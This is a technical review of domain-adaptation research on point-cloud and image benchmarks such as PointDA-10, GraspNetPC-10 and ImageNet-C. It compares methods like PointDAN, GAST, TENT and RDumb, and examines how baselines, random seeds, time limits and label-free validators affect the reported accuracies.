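By Qin and colleagues' counts, chairs make up 801 of ScanNet-10's 1,769 test objects, so a program that always answers "chair" would be 45.3% accurate. PointDAN was 33.0% accurate on ModelNet→ScanNet, more than 12 points lower. Even a PointNet trained on labeled ScanNet objects was only about 8 points more accurate than always answering "chair".

Chairs are also the most common class in the ModelNet training set, so picking the most common source class gives "chair" without target labels. With ShapeNet as the source, the same rule would pick "table" and score only 17.0% on ScanNet.

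PointDAN had still learned more than the constant answer, which has a class-average accuracy of only 10% because it gets one class entirely right and the other nine entirely wrong. Plain and class-average accuracy also differ on ModelNet→ShapeNet, for which Qin and colleagues published results by class.

| Class | ShapeNet test objects | No adaptation (%) | PointDAN (%) | Target-supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
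| Bathtub | 85 | 59.4 | 84.7 | 88.9 |
| Bed | 23 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 88.6 |
| Bookshelf | 50 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 47.8 |
| Cabinet | 126 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 88.0 |
| Chair | 662 | 55.7 | 81.9 | 96.6 |
| Lamp | 232 | 43.5 | 63.3 | 90.9 |
| Monitor | 112 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 93.7 |
| Plant | 30 | 60.0 | 82.3 | 57.1 |
| Sofa | 330 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 92.7 |
| Table | 842 | 39.7 | 82.9 | 91.1 |
| Class average | – | 37.3 | 51.0 | 83.5 |
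| Plain accuracy | 2,492 | 42.5 | 64.2 | 90.5 |

PointDAN raised overall accuracy by 21.7 points and average per-class accuracy by 13.7. Tables and chairs make up 60% of the test set and, calculated from the per-class results, account for almost 90% of the gain in overall accuracy. Accuracy on beds, cabinets and sofas stayed near zero, although the model trained on labelled target data recognised about nine in ten of each.

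Qin and colleagues cite the uneven training data as a cause and note that sofas are easy to confuse with beds. Rarity can't explain the errors on sofas, though, because sofas are the second most common class in ModelNet's training set and the third most common in ShapeNet's. Beds are rare in ShapeNet, but ModelNet has 515 labelled beds.

### Self-supervised tasks and a higher ceiling

Achituve and colleagues trained the network on a second task that needs no labels. Their method, DefRec, scatters the points in one region of a target object and trains the network to restore them. This resembles filling in the parts a scanner missed, so the network has to learn how the target objects are built.

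They combined DefRec with *Point Cloud Mixup* (PCM), which makes new training examples from labelled source objects. A new example might take 60% of its points from a chair and 40% from a table, and be labelled 60% chair and 40% table. DefRec and PCM together averaged 68.6% over the six tasks, compared with 62.2% for a source-only model.

That source-only model was 13.5 points more accurate than PointDAN was with adaptation in 2019. The set-up had changed in several ways, including the DGCNN backbone and the aligned axes. Target-supervised accuracy on ScanNet rose from 53.2% to 78.4%, so most of the errors in 2019 could have been avoided even with incomplete scans.

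No experiment isolates how much of this increase came from DGCNN. Rotating every object in a domain the same way should have little effect on a model trained and tested within that domain, so most of the increase probably came from the backbone and training procedure. Without adaptation, DGCNN still transferred poorly to ScanNet, reaching 43.8% from ModelNet and 42.5% from ShapeNet, both below the accuracy of always predicting "chair".

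The new set-up also removed most of PointDAN's advantage over the source-only model. When Achituve and colleagues ran PointDAN with DGCNN, it averaged 63.1%, only 0.9 points higher. The adversarial method DANN averaged 57.0%, worse than the source-only model, which is known as negative transfer.

Later papers often give PointDAN an unfairly low baseline of 56.3%, which makes the method look harmful. That figure matches, task by task, a separate experiment in which Achituve and colleagues added PCM to PointDAN and its accuracy fell. They suspected that PCM interferes with PointDAN's two classifiers.

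### Geometry and pseudo-labels

*Geometry-Aware Self-Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Object Point Clouds* (2021) introduced GAST, which trains a network on two self-supervised tasks. In the first, GAST samples an object's points twice, rotates the two samples about different axes by multiples of 90 degrees, and combines them. The network must identify both rotations. In the second, GAST divides the space around the object into 27 cells and scatters the points in one of them. The network must identify that cell. Errors count more in strongly curved regions, which carry more information about the shape.

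GAST also trains on pseudo-labels for target objects, but only those the model predicts with a probability above about 95%. More objects pass this threshold as the model improves. Average accuracy was 69.5% with the two geometric tasks alone, 65.8% with pseudo-labels alone, and 73.0% with the full method.

On ModelNet→ScanNet, GAST raised plain accuracy from 43.8% to 59.8%, clearly above what a constant answer would score. The class average rose less, from 44.1% to 54.5%. Chairs and tables again account for most of the gain in plain accuracy, about 85% when calculated from the class results.

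GAST still classified only 2.0% of cabinets correctly, compared with 73.2% for a model trained with target labels. This could partly reflect a mismatch in what the label means, since nightstands may be a poor guide to the cabinets in scanned rooms. For sofas and beds, the near-zero results on ShapeNet in 2019 may be partly due to the unaligned axes or the older backbone, because DGCNN recognised about 31% of the sofas and 32% of the beds in ScanNet even without adaptation.

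The target-supervised model isn't an upper limit for every class. It recognised 72% of ScanNet's plants, while both the source-only model and GAST recognised 96%. ScanNet has only 88 plants for training, compared with ModelNet's 240, so the source labels may be more useful. The test set also has only 25 plants, so each one changes the score by 4 points.

*Domain Adaptation on Point Clouds via Geometry-Aware Implicits* trains a network to predict the distance from any position in space to the nearest surface, which encourages similar features for dense and sparse scans of the same shape. With GAST's pseudo-labelling added, the method averaged 73.2% accuracy across all tasks, 0.2 points above GAST. This lead is weak evidence that the method is better, because sampling error alone is about 1.2 points on a ScanNet task.

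### Source-free results and the state in 2026

Source-free methods have made most of their progress on CAD targets. *High-order Neighborhoods Know More* (Jiang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) introduced Hyper-SFDA, which groups target objects by relations among several neighbours at once and encourages similar predictions within each group. With PointNet, it averaged 60.6%, almost 12 points above PointDAN's original result. But it scored only 33.2% on ModelNet→ScanNet, and its 27.5% on ShapeNet→ScanNet was below PointDAN's 33.9%.

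All the methods that Jiang and colleagues compare, whether or not they use source data, score below 45.3% on both ScanNet tasks. SHOT does well on ModelNet, scoring 67.6% when adapted from ScanNet and 75.8% from ShapeNet, but it scores only 31.8% and 24.3% on the ScanNet tasks. This may be because SHOT encourages a model to predict all classes equally often, which suits ModelNet's nearly balanced test set but not ScanNet's, which has many chairs. Missing parts in the scanned objects could produce the same pattern, so the scores don't establish the cause.

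*CLIPoint3D* (Singha, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average so far. It turns each point cloud into ten depth maps, which are images that record distance, and passes them to CLIP. The CLIP model is frozen, but the method adds small trainable modules to it and also uses features from a PointNet. It keeps the half of the views with the most confident predictions and matches the source and target features, giving uncertain target objects less influence. The method uses only 64 labelled source objects per class.

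CLIPoint3D averages 75.7%, which Singha and colleagues report as a gain of 3.5 points over the best earlier method. But their comparison uses versions of the two geometry-aware methods from 2021 that lack pseudo-labels. With pseudo-labels, the better of the two reached 73.2%, so the lead is 2.5 points.

All of that lead comes from tasks where CAD models are the target. The next table shows accuracy in per cent, with the average over the four CAD-target tasks calculated from the published results.

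| Method | Year and backbone | ModelNet→ScanNet | ShapeNet→ScanNet | Four CAD-target tasks | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "chair" | – | 45.3 | 45.3 | 19.1 | 27.8 |
| PointDAN | 2019, PointNet | 33.0 | 33.9 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| Source-only | 2020, DGCNN | 43.8 | 42.5 | 71.7 | 62.2 |
| DefRec and PCM | 2020, DGCNN | 51.8 | 54.5 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
| GAST | 2021, DGCNN | 59.8 | 56.7 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
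| Geometry-aware implicits | 2021, DGCNN | 58.6 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| Hyper-SFDA | 2024, PointNet | 33.2 | 27.5 | 75.8 | 60.6 |
| CLIPoint3D | 2026, CLIP and PointNet | 53.5 | 55.3 | 86.4 | 75.7 |
| Target-supervised | 2020, DGCNN | 78.4 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 89.5 |

On ModelNet→ScanNet, CLIPoint3D is 6.3 points below GAST, a method five years older. The overall average has improved, but transfer from CAD models to real scans has stalled below 60%, almost 20 points short of the target-supervised model. CLIP's general knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty, since without any training on point clouds it scored 17.0% on ScanNet. Always answering "table" would give the same score, though the match may be a coincidence.

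### Test sets that separate the shifts

GraspNetPC-10 comes closer to isolating the effect of the sensor. *Domain Adaptation on Point Clouds via Geometry-Aware Implicits* introduced the dataset along with an adaptation method. It contains scans of ten classes of object from two depth cameras, a Kinect and a RealSense, and synthetic scans of the same objects in similar scenes. The synthetic domain has 12,000 training clouds, and each camera's domain has about 11,000 for training and 2,560 for testing. The synthetic domain is used only as a source, so there are four transfer tasks.

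Without adaptation, DGCNN averaged 59.4% accuracy on these tasks, compared with 96.4% for models trained on labeled target data. Sensor differences can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when the domains contain the same objects. Switching cameras from Kinect to RealSense hurt accuracy about as much as moving from synthetic data to RealSense, with accuracies of 53.4% and 54.4% respectively.

The ranking of methods changes too. PointDAN averaged 74.4% and GAST 65.1% without pseudo-labels, although GAST was better on PointDA-10. The implicit-surface method reached 84.4% with pseudo-labels in 2021, and CLIPoint3D reached 92.2% in 2026. Singha and colleagues report a 16.4-point margin for CLIPoint3D, but its margin over the 2021 result is 7.8 points.

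A method that is highly accurate on GraspNetPC-10 may not be on ScanNet, because recognising a known object scanned with a different camera is easier than recognising an unfamiliar chair with parts missing.

Corrupted versions of ModelNet40, the full 40-class collection, separate the shifts further by applying one kind of damage at a time to known test objects, as ImageNet-C does. *3D-BBDA* (Rai, Jangid and colleagues, 2026) lists errors for 15 corruptions in one such set, ModelNet-40C. The table shows some of these errors for PointNet and GDANet, a more recent point-cloud network, both without adaptation.

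| Corruption | PointNet error (%) | GDANet error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced point density | 12.9 | 24.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 18.7 | 27.2 |
| Shear | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| Occlusion | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| Simulated laser scan | 59.0 | 72.8 |
| Rotation | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| Added background points | 95.3 | 61.0 |
| Mean over all 15 | 35.9 | 34.0 |

The two means are close, but the networks fail on different corruptions. PointNet performs well with fewer points and very badly with stray background points, likely because it uses maximum values, which let a few distant points determine many of the features. GDANet does better on rotation and background points but worse on occlusion.

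Occlusion harms both networks much more than reduced density does. This suggests that missing parts contribute more to ScanNet's difficulty than sparse sampling does, although the comparison also depends on how strong each corruption is.

Adaptation also helps more with some shifts than others. Rai and colleagues' method uses only the source model's predictions and a separate feature extractor that needs no training. It averages the features of target objects with the same predicted class, compares each object with these averages, and combines the result with the original prediction. With PointNet, it lowered the error from 72.8% to 59.6% under rotation, but only from 56.3% to 51.8% under occlusion. The error was still 93.6% when background points were added.

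Achituve and colleagues built PointSegDA from 3D models of human bodies. A network must assign every point to one of eight parts, such as the hand or the torso, which it can't do from overall shape alone. The four domains differ in people, poses and the distribution of points, so PointSegDA mixes several kinds of shift, as PointDA-10 does. It has fewer than 400 bodies in total, and the smallest domain has only eight for testing.

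## How accuracy after adaptation is measured and compared

PointDAN's 48.7% accuracy on PointDA-10 is hard to judge without knowing the same network's accuracy before adaptation and the accuracy it could reach if trained with target labels. Scores also depend on the protocol, including whether the method sees each target image once or several times and whether it is reset for each new corruption.

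### Final accuracy, gain and share of the gap

*Final accuracy* is how often the adapted model is right, which matters most to anyone who has to use it. *Gain* is the final accuracy minus that of the source-only model. The *share of the gap closed* compares this gain with the room for improvement:

share = (adapted − source-only) / (target-supervised − source-only).

PointDAN gains 13.8 points out of a possible 41.7, or about a third, in the averages that Qin and colleagues published. The table compares it with two later methods, using the source-only and target-supervised DGCNN from 2020 for both later methods. All figures are averages over the six tasks, in per cent or percentage points.

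| Method | Source-only | Adapted | Target-supervised | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointDAN | 34.9 | 48.7 | 76.6 | 13.8 | 33% |
| DefRec and PCM | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.5 | 6.4 | 23% |
| GAST | 62.2 | 73.0 | 89.5 | 10.8 | 40% |

PointDAN has the lowest accuracy of the three methods and the largest gain. It closed a larger share of its gap than DefRec with PCM did. GAST gained less than PointDAN but had less room to improve, so it closed the largest share.

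Accuracy gain favours methods that start from a weak model, because easy mistakes remain to be corrected. The share of the gap closed between the source-only accuracy and an upper limit allows for this, but it needs a trustworthy limit and becomes unstable when the gap is small. On Webcam→DSLR, for example, the source-only model in one comparison scored 99.1%, so if the limit is 100%, one more correct image out of 498 closes 22% of the gap. The share loses its meaning where training on source labels gives higher accuracy than training on target labels, as with ScanNet's plants.

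The gain in points and the share of the gap closed can also rank tasks differently. PointDAN gained 14.9 points on ScanNet→ModelNet and 10.7 on ModelNet→ScanNet, but it closed 29% of the gap to target-supervised accuracy on the first and 35% on the second. ModelNet→ScanNet had less room for improvement because the target-supervised PointNet reached only 53.2% on ScanNet.

### One pass or several, and which images count

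In an online test, TENT predicts each batch before taking the gradient step on it, so each step helps only later images. The online score therefore averages lower accuracy on early batches with higher accuracy on later ones, and the balance depends on the dataset's size. With batches of 64, one pass takes about 780 steps on 50,000 ImageNet-C images, compared with eight on the DSLR domain of Office-31. Thopalli and colleagues ran every method for five passes, or 40 steps on DSLR.

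The experimenter must also decide whether to test the model on the examples used for adaptation or on new ones. PointDA-10 has separate target test sets, while the usual Office-31 protocol tests on the same images used for adaptation. The difference matters when a deployed model stops adapting but stays in use.

Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) argue in *BoTTA* that phones and security cameras will adapt their models occasionally, when they have the data and computing power, rather than with every prediction. In their benchmark, a method adapts a model to a small set of images and then freezes it. They measure accuracy both on that set and on the wider target data, using CIFAR-10-C and PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Many recent methods struggled with small adaptation sets and did not generalise to categories missing from them. SHOT did better,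 multiplying accuracy by 2.25 with 512 images. On a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, it needed only 8% more peak memory than the unadapted model.

Freezing a model can ruin its accuracy even when adaptation seems to be going well. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5 under various time limits. In one test, each method had one second of extra computing time per corruption, enough for TENT to adapt to roughly the first 18 of 781 batches. TENT was 32.1% accurate on those batches and 0.1% on the rest, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

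Sreeram and colleagues attribute the failure to batch normalisation. TENT uses the current batch's statistics while adapting, but the frozen model relied on a running average computed from too few batches. A version of SHOT that kept the source statistics maintained its accuracy at 32.2%. The gradient steps alone probably did not ruin TENT's model, but accuracy measured on the adaptation batches would not have revealed the problem.

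### Batch size and the order of classes

Larger batches give steadier estimates of normalisation statistics if all the images in a batch come from the same domain. *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts* (2023) tests TENT with batch sizes of 10, 50, 64 and 200 on CIFAR-10 streams that switch between five corruptions. Batches of 10 gave the worst results on most streams. But when the corruption changed quickly, TENT was less robust than test-time training, which adapts to one image at a time. The paper's explanation is that TENT requires each corruption to last much longer than a batch.

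Most benchmarks shuffle the classes, so a batch of 64 ImageNet images contains many kinds of object. A fixed camera may record the same car for hundreds of frames. The mean and variance of a batch of these frames reflect the car as well as the weather, and normalising with them removes some of the information that identifies it as a car.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduces TTAB, a benchmark that runs ten methods under the same conditions, including streams sorted by class. On those streams, re-estimating statistics and TENT did worse than no adaptation. Across the benchmark, no method worked for every kind of shift, and results depended heavily on the source model and settings.

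A shuffled benchmark makes TENT look better than it should, but it puts LAME at a disadvantage. LAME adjusts a model's predictions without changing its weights, and it is designed for streams where similar images arrive together. On the shuffled images of Sreeram and colleagues, it was less accurate than the unadapted model in all 240 timed comparisons.

### Resets and collapse on long streams

The usual ImageNet-C protocol restores the original weights before each corruption and severity, so a method never adapts to more than 50,000 images without a reset. In use, a model isn't told when the corruption changes. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens without these resets. It defines *collapse* as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation.

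Earlier work had joined the 15 severity-5 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues built streams ten times as long, called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two corruptions, and over the stream one weakens as the other strengthens, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. The severities are chosen to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 nearly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2% depending on the stream's difficulty, so if an adapted model's accuracy falls over time, harder images are unlikely to be the cause.

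The table gives average accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

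EATA skips images whose predictions are uncertain or resemble the average of earlier predictions, and it penalises moving away from the original weights. ETA is the same method without the penalty. On the shorter stream, the penalty seems to lower accuracy by two points. On the medium CCC streams, EATA scores 35.4% and ETA collapses to 1.1%, so a user relying on the shorter test would have picked the wrong method. CoTTA also collapses, although it restores a random 0.1% of its weights at every step to prevent collapse.

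RDumb is ETA with all the original weights restored every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It beat every other method in the table. Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, so little accuracy is lost with each restart. On the four development corruptions, intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps gave accuracies within 0.7 points of one another, but resetting every 125 steps gave an accuracy 4.6 points below that of the best interval.

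RDumb's advantage over EATA is less general than it appears in the table. On the hard streams, the two methods' results overlap once the variation between runs is included. Press and colleagues also tried nine backbones, and EATA was slightly ahead with two of them on the medium streams and ahead with four on the hard streams. With a Swin transformer on the hard streams, RDumb scored 8.0% and the unadapted model 9.3%, so RDumb had collapsed by their definition. But EATA failed more seriously with a standard vision transformer on the medium streams, where it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

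Accuracy with re-estimated statistics never collapsed in the ResNet-50 tests, because the method computes the statistics anew for each batch, whereas entropy minimisation carries its errors from one batch to the next. Press and colleagues observed that the adapted weights kept growing during a long run, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had fallen, too late to be a useful warning.

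Later work supports resetting as a baseline that new methods should beat. Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found only one method that was robust to how its settings were chosen, and it resets the model at every step. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) includes RDumb among its baselines and repeats a sequence of four difficult ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times to provoke collapse. It also adapts a DomainNet-based test to do the same with changes in picture style.

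Researchers still choose how long to make the test. *RDumb++* (2026), which bases resets on detected changes in the data, uses nine CCC streams of one million images each, covering three speeds of change and three random seeds. Each stream is longer than the joined ImageNet-C stream but less than a seventh of the original CCC length, so the test would not reveal a method's collapse after two million images.

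### Deadlines and computing time

Even tests that run for millions of images usually wait for each adaptation step to finish before supplying the next batch, whereas in a live system new images keep arriving. Sreeram and colleagues measured the effect of not waiting. Without adaptation, their ResNet-50 takes about 39 milliseconds to classify a batch of 64 images on a single graphics card. In their strictest test, a new batch arrives about every 40 milliseconds, and any batch the system misses counts as wrong.

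| Method | Time per batch, relative to no adaptation | Accuracy without a deadline (%) | Batches classified in time (%) | Accuracy with missed batches as errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.0 | 18.2 | 100 | 18.2 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 1.1 | 31.7 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| TENT | 2.5 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| ETA | 2.5 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 4.1 | 49.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 |

Of these five methods, CMF (2024) is the most accurate without a deadline but the least accurate with one. Under the deadline, it classifies only a quarter of the batches, so its accuracy cannot exceed 25%, which is lower than the accuracy from re-estimating statistics.

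Counting every missed batch as an error is a harsh rule. Based on the table, ETA would score about 29% and CMF about 25% if an unadapted copy of the network answered for the missed batches. Both would beat no adaptation, but re-estimating the statistics would still score highest, at 31%. Running a second copy also takes computing power that a small device may lack.

Sreeram and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15 corruptions under 16 kinds of time limit, including penalties for late answers and caps on total adaptation time, which made 240 timed comparisons. CMF was the best method on 10 of the 15 corruptions without a limit but won only 29 of the 240 timed comparisons. ETA won on none of the 15 without a limit but won 103 of the 240 with one. When batches arrived at a quarter of the full rate, the ranking was almost the same as without a time limit. The winners also changed on a Raspberry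 Pi, so this ranking of speed and accuracy does not hold on all hardware.

### Unequal baselines

On PointDA-10, as on Office-31 and OfficeHome, papers report different source-only accuracies even when the network has the same name. On ModelNet→ShapeNet, Qin and colleagues report 42.5% for the source-only PointNet, and Thopalli and colleagues report 52.1%. The original network had only one batch-normalisation layer of the kind that TENT adjusts, so Thopalli and colleagues added four more.

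The proposed method, CATTAn, stores the main directions in which source features vary and aligns the target features with them. The table shows accuracy in per cent for both papers.

| Task | Source-only, Qin and colleagues | PointDAN | Source-only, Thopalli and colleagues | TENT | CATTAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet→ShapeNet | 42.5 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 62.4 |
| ModelNet→ScanNet | 22.3 | 33.0 | 15.7 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
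| ShapeNet→ModelNet | 39.9 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 54.4 |
| ShapeNet→ScanNet | 23.5 | 33.9 | 12.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| ScanNet→ModelNet | 34.2 | 49.1 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 48.6 |
| ScanNet→ShapeNet | 46.9 | 64.1 | 52.1 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| Average | 34.9 | 48.7 | 37.2 | 41.6 | 45.4 |

The two source-only averages differ by only 2.3 points, but the gap on individual tasks reaches 11.4 points. The modified network starts higher on CAD targets and lower on ScanNet. On ShapeNet→ModelNet, CATTAn has the higher final accuracy, but PointDAN has the larger gain, 7.7 points against 3.1. On ShapeNet→ScanNet, PointDAN has the higher final accuracy, but CATTAn has the larger gain, 14.3 points against 10.4. PointDAN also trains with the source data, which CATTAn does not keep, so neither comparison isolates the quality of the adaptation method.

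The same method can reduce error by very different amounts on two networks. Mirza and colleagues tested DUA on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. It lowered the error of a ResNet-26 from 49.2% to 26.8%, a gain of 22.4 points. It lowered the error of a stronger network from 18.3% to 12.1%, a gain of only 6.2 points, but after adaptation the stronger network made fewer than half as many mistakes as the ResNet-26.

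A paper may also report lower accuracy for a competing method than other papers do. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64, TENT averages 33.5% in Thopalli and colleagues' paper and 42.9% in Sreeram and colleagues' paper. The unadapted models are much closer, at 17.6% and 18.2%. Thopalli and colleagues ran TENT for five passes over the data and Sreeram and colleagues for one, but the training settings probably differ too, so the number of passes may not be the cause. CATTAn's 41.6% is 8.1 points above the lower TENT score and 1.3 points below the higher one.

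The safest way to compare methods is to run them all from the same source model under the same protocol, as Thopalli and colleagues did in their own experiments. This gives every method the same starting point, though the shared settings can still suit one method better than another.

### What an average over tasks hides

TENT raised average accuracy on PointDA-10 by 4.5 points over the modified source-only model, but 86% of the total gain came from the two tasks with ScanNet as the target. Accuracy on those two tasks was still far below the 45.3% that always answering "chair" would achieve. On ScanNet→ModelNet, TENT lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 38.1%. Thopalli and colleagues report an average of 42.0% for TENT, but the six results in their table average 41.6%.

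An average can also hide a loss on ImageNet-C. Sreeram and colleagues found that re-estimating statistics raised mean accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7% but lowered accuracy under defocus blur from 17.9% to 15.1%. Someone whose camera is often out of focus would do better without the method. Papers can reveal such cases by reporting the worst change on any task and the number of tasks that got worse.

Wins on many tasks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the tasks overlap and so are not independent tests. OfficeHome has 12 tasks but only four sets of target images, each used in three tasks. If a method happens to suit the mislabelled pictures in one domain, it has that advantage in three tasks.

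### What three random seeds can show

A random seed fixes the chance elements of an experiment, such as the order of the training images and the starting values of new layers. Qin et al. and Thopalli et al. each ran their experiments three times and reported the averages without the spread. Averaging reduces the effect of a single lucky run, but without the spread a reader can't tell whether a one-point lead exceeds the usual variation between runs.

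Three runs also give only a rough estimate of that variation. If s is their standard deviation and the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± 4.30 × s / √3,

or about ± 2.5 s. With s = 0.5 points, the interval extends 1.2 points either way. For two methods with that same spread and three runs each, a difference of less than about 1.1 points could easily be chance. Many published leads are smaller.

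Three seeds are unlikely to reveal an occasional failure. A method that collapses in one run out of ten has a 73% chance of completing three runs without a collapse. Press and colleagues ran nine streams at each difficulty, and one method, SLR, averaged 22.2% on the easy streams with a spread of 18.4 points. This spread means that SLR worked well on some streams and failed on others, so its average does not describe a typical run.

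What the seed controls matters as much as the number of seeds. In CCC it changes the order of the corruptions, which tests whether a method still works after different sequences of them. In many other experiments it changes only the training, so the spread across runs leaves out sampling error, as it does for Office-31's DSLR pictures. If every run also starts from the same trained source model, the results leave out the variation between source models. Sreeram and colleagues used a single seed for ImageNet-C and reported that seeds made a negligible difference there. That is plausible with a fixed pretrained network and 50,000 images per corruption, but the result would be a poor guide to a PointDA-10 task, where the source model is newly trained and the ModelNet test set has 856 objects.

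## Choosing a method's settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the learning rate, the weight of each loss term and when training stops. In supervised learning, developers choose these by measuring accuracy on held-out labelled data. In practice, users of unsupervised adaptation have no target labels to do this with. Benchmarks include target labels, so researchers can use them to choose settings even if the method never trains on them.

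### What tuning on target labels adds to a score

Using target labels to choose a model is common. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 adaptation papers from leading conferences, 35 of which came with official code. The code for 33 of those 35 did this. Six papers claimed to use one of three established label-free rules, but the code for five of them used target labels.

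An invented example shows how this can mislead. The table gives the target accuracy, in per cent, of two methods at three settings each.

| Method (invented) | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Best setting | Average setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 73 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 74 |

A researcher who tunes methods A and B on target labels reports that A is 5 points better, but a user who has no labels and picks a setting at random will do 4 points better with B on average.

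Chance inflates scores further. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent random error of 1 point, roughly the sampling error on Office-31's DSLR domain. The highest-scoring of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 2.5 points better. In practice the inflation is smaller, because models tested on the same images share some of their error.

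### Six validators and their failures

A *validator* is a rule for choosing settings or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) without target labels. It scores each candidate, and the user keeps the one with the best score.

*Source accuracy*, the simplest validator, assumes that a model that does better on the source will also do better on the target. But adaptation often lowers source accuracy a little while raising target accuracy, so this rule can favour the model that has adapted least. It also needs labelled source data, which is unavailable in source-free adaptation.

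*Importance-weighted validation* gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target:

estimated target error = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) · error(x_i), where w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x).

Here P_S and P_T are the input distributions of the source and target domains. Multiplying by w replaces each input's source frequency with its target frequency, so under covariate shift the estimate is correct on average if every kind of target input also occurs in the source. In practice, the weights come from a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. If the classifier gives one source picture a 99% chance of coming from the target and another a 1% chance, the first counts almost 10,000 times as much as the second. As a result, when the domains hardly overlap, as with photographs and doodles, the score can depend mostly on a few unusual source pictures.

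*Deep embedded validation* (DEV) applies this idea to a network's features and adds a correction to make the estimate less noisy. The correction divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become extremely large when the weights are nearly equal.

*Prediction entropy* favours confident models, even when they are wrong. An OfficeHome model that had collapsed and gave "chair" a probability of 99.9% for every picture would have an average entropy of about 0.01, close to the ideal of zero. A model that gave its first choice 90% and spread the rest evenly over the other 64 classes would have an entropy of 0.74, so it would rank below the collapsed model even if its first choice were always right.

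When Cygert and colleagues tuned TENT on ImageNet-C, the setting with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 1.5%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model and 31.4% for the best setting. TENT minimises entropy, so a very low value can mean that adaptation has gone too far.

*Soft neighbourhood density* (SND) measures how many close neighbours each target image has in feature space. A high score can mean that the images form tight groups, ideally one per class. But a model that maps every image to the same small region also scores highly.

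The *transfer score* combines three measurements to cover such gaps. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, define it as

T = −U + H + |M| / ln K,

where K is the number of classes. U measures how unevenly the final classifier divides the feature space. It is the average squared difference between the angles separating the classes' weight vectors and the angle they would have if equally spaced. H, the Hopkins statistic, approaches 1 when the target features form clear clusters. M is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it is high when a model is confident about each image but uses many classes overall. A model that always answers "chair" has an M near zero.

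Yang and colleagues tested the transfer score on VisDA-17, where the source is computer renderings and the target is photographs. They tried five values of one setting of MCC, a 2020 method that reduces confusion between classes on the target. The score ranked the five models in the same order as their target accuracy, which ranged from 51.0% to 76.5%.

The score can still fail when a method's training directly raises one of the score's parts. Yang and colleagues give the example of SAFN, which trains a network to produce larger features and also concentrates them. This raises H without necessarily separating the classes.

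M also favours balanced predictions. Suppose one of ten classes makes up 45% of the target, as chairs do in ScanNet's test set, and the other nine share the rest equally. A perfect classifier then scores 0.82 on the last term of the formula, while a confident classifier that wrongly predicts all ten classes equally often scores 1.

### Re-running methods under common rules

After their audit, Musgrave and colleagues tested algorithms from 20 papers on all the Office-31 and OfficeHome tasks and on one handwritten-digit task. They tried 100 random settings for each algorithm on each task. For both Office benchmarks, they used the same ResNet-50 backbone, optimiser and batch size throughout. They trained on 80% of each domain and measured class-average accuracy on the unseen 20% of the target domain.

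The re-run first used target labels to choose the settings. DANN, a 2016 method, reached 86.7% on Office-31 and 65.7% on OfficeHome, compared with 81.3% and 62.6% for the source-only model. The best results were 88.7% for MCC combined with DANN on Office-31 and 69.8% for MCC alone on OfficeHome. Papers from 2021 had reported average leads over DANN of up to 20.3 points on a single OfficeHome task, but the largest lead in the re-run was 7.9 points. Seven of the 29 variants tested had a lower average than the source-only model on OfficeHome, even with settings chosen using target labels.

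Testing every method under the same rules can put some at a disadvantage. SymNet averaged 83.1% on Office-31 here and 88.2% in Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's tests. The stricter scoring probably explains only about one point of the 5.1-point gap, so the smaller training sets or the shared optimiser may also have lowered SymNet's score.

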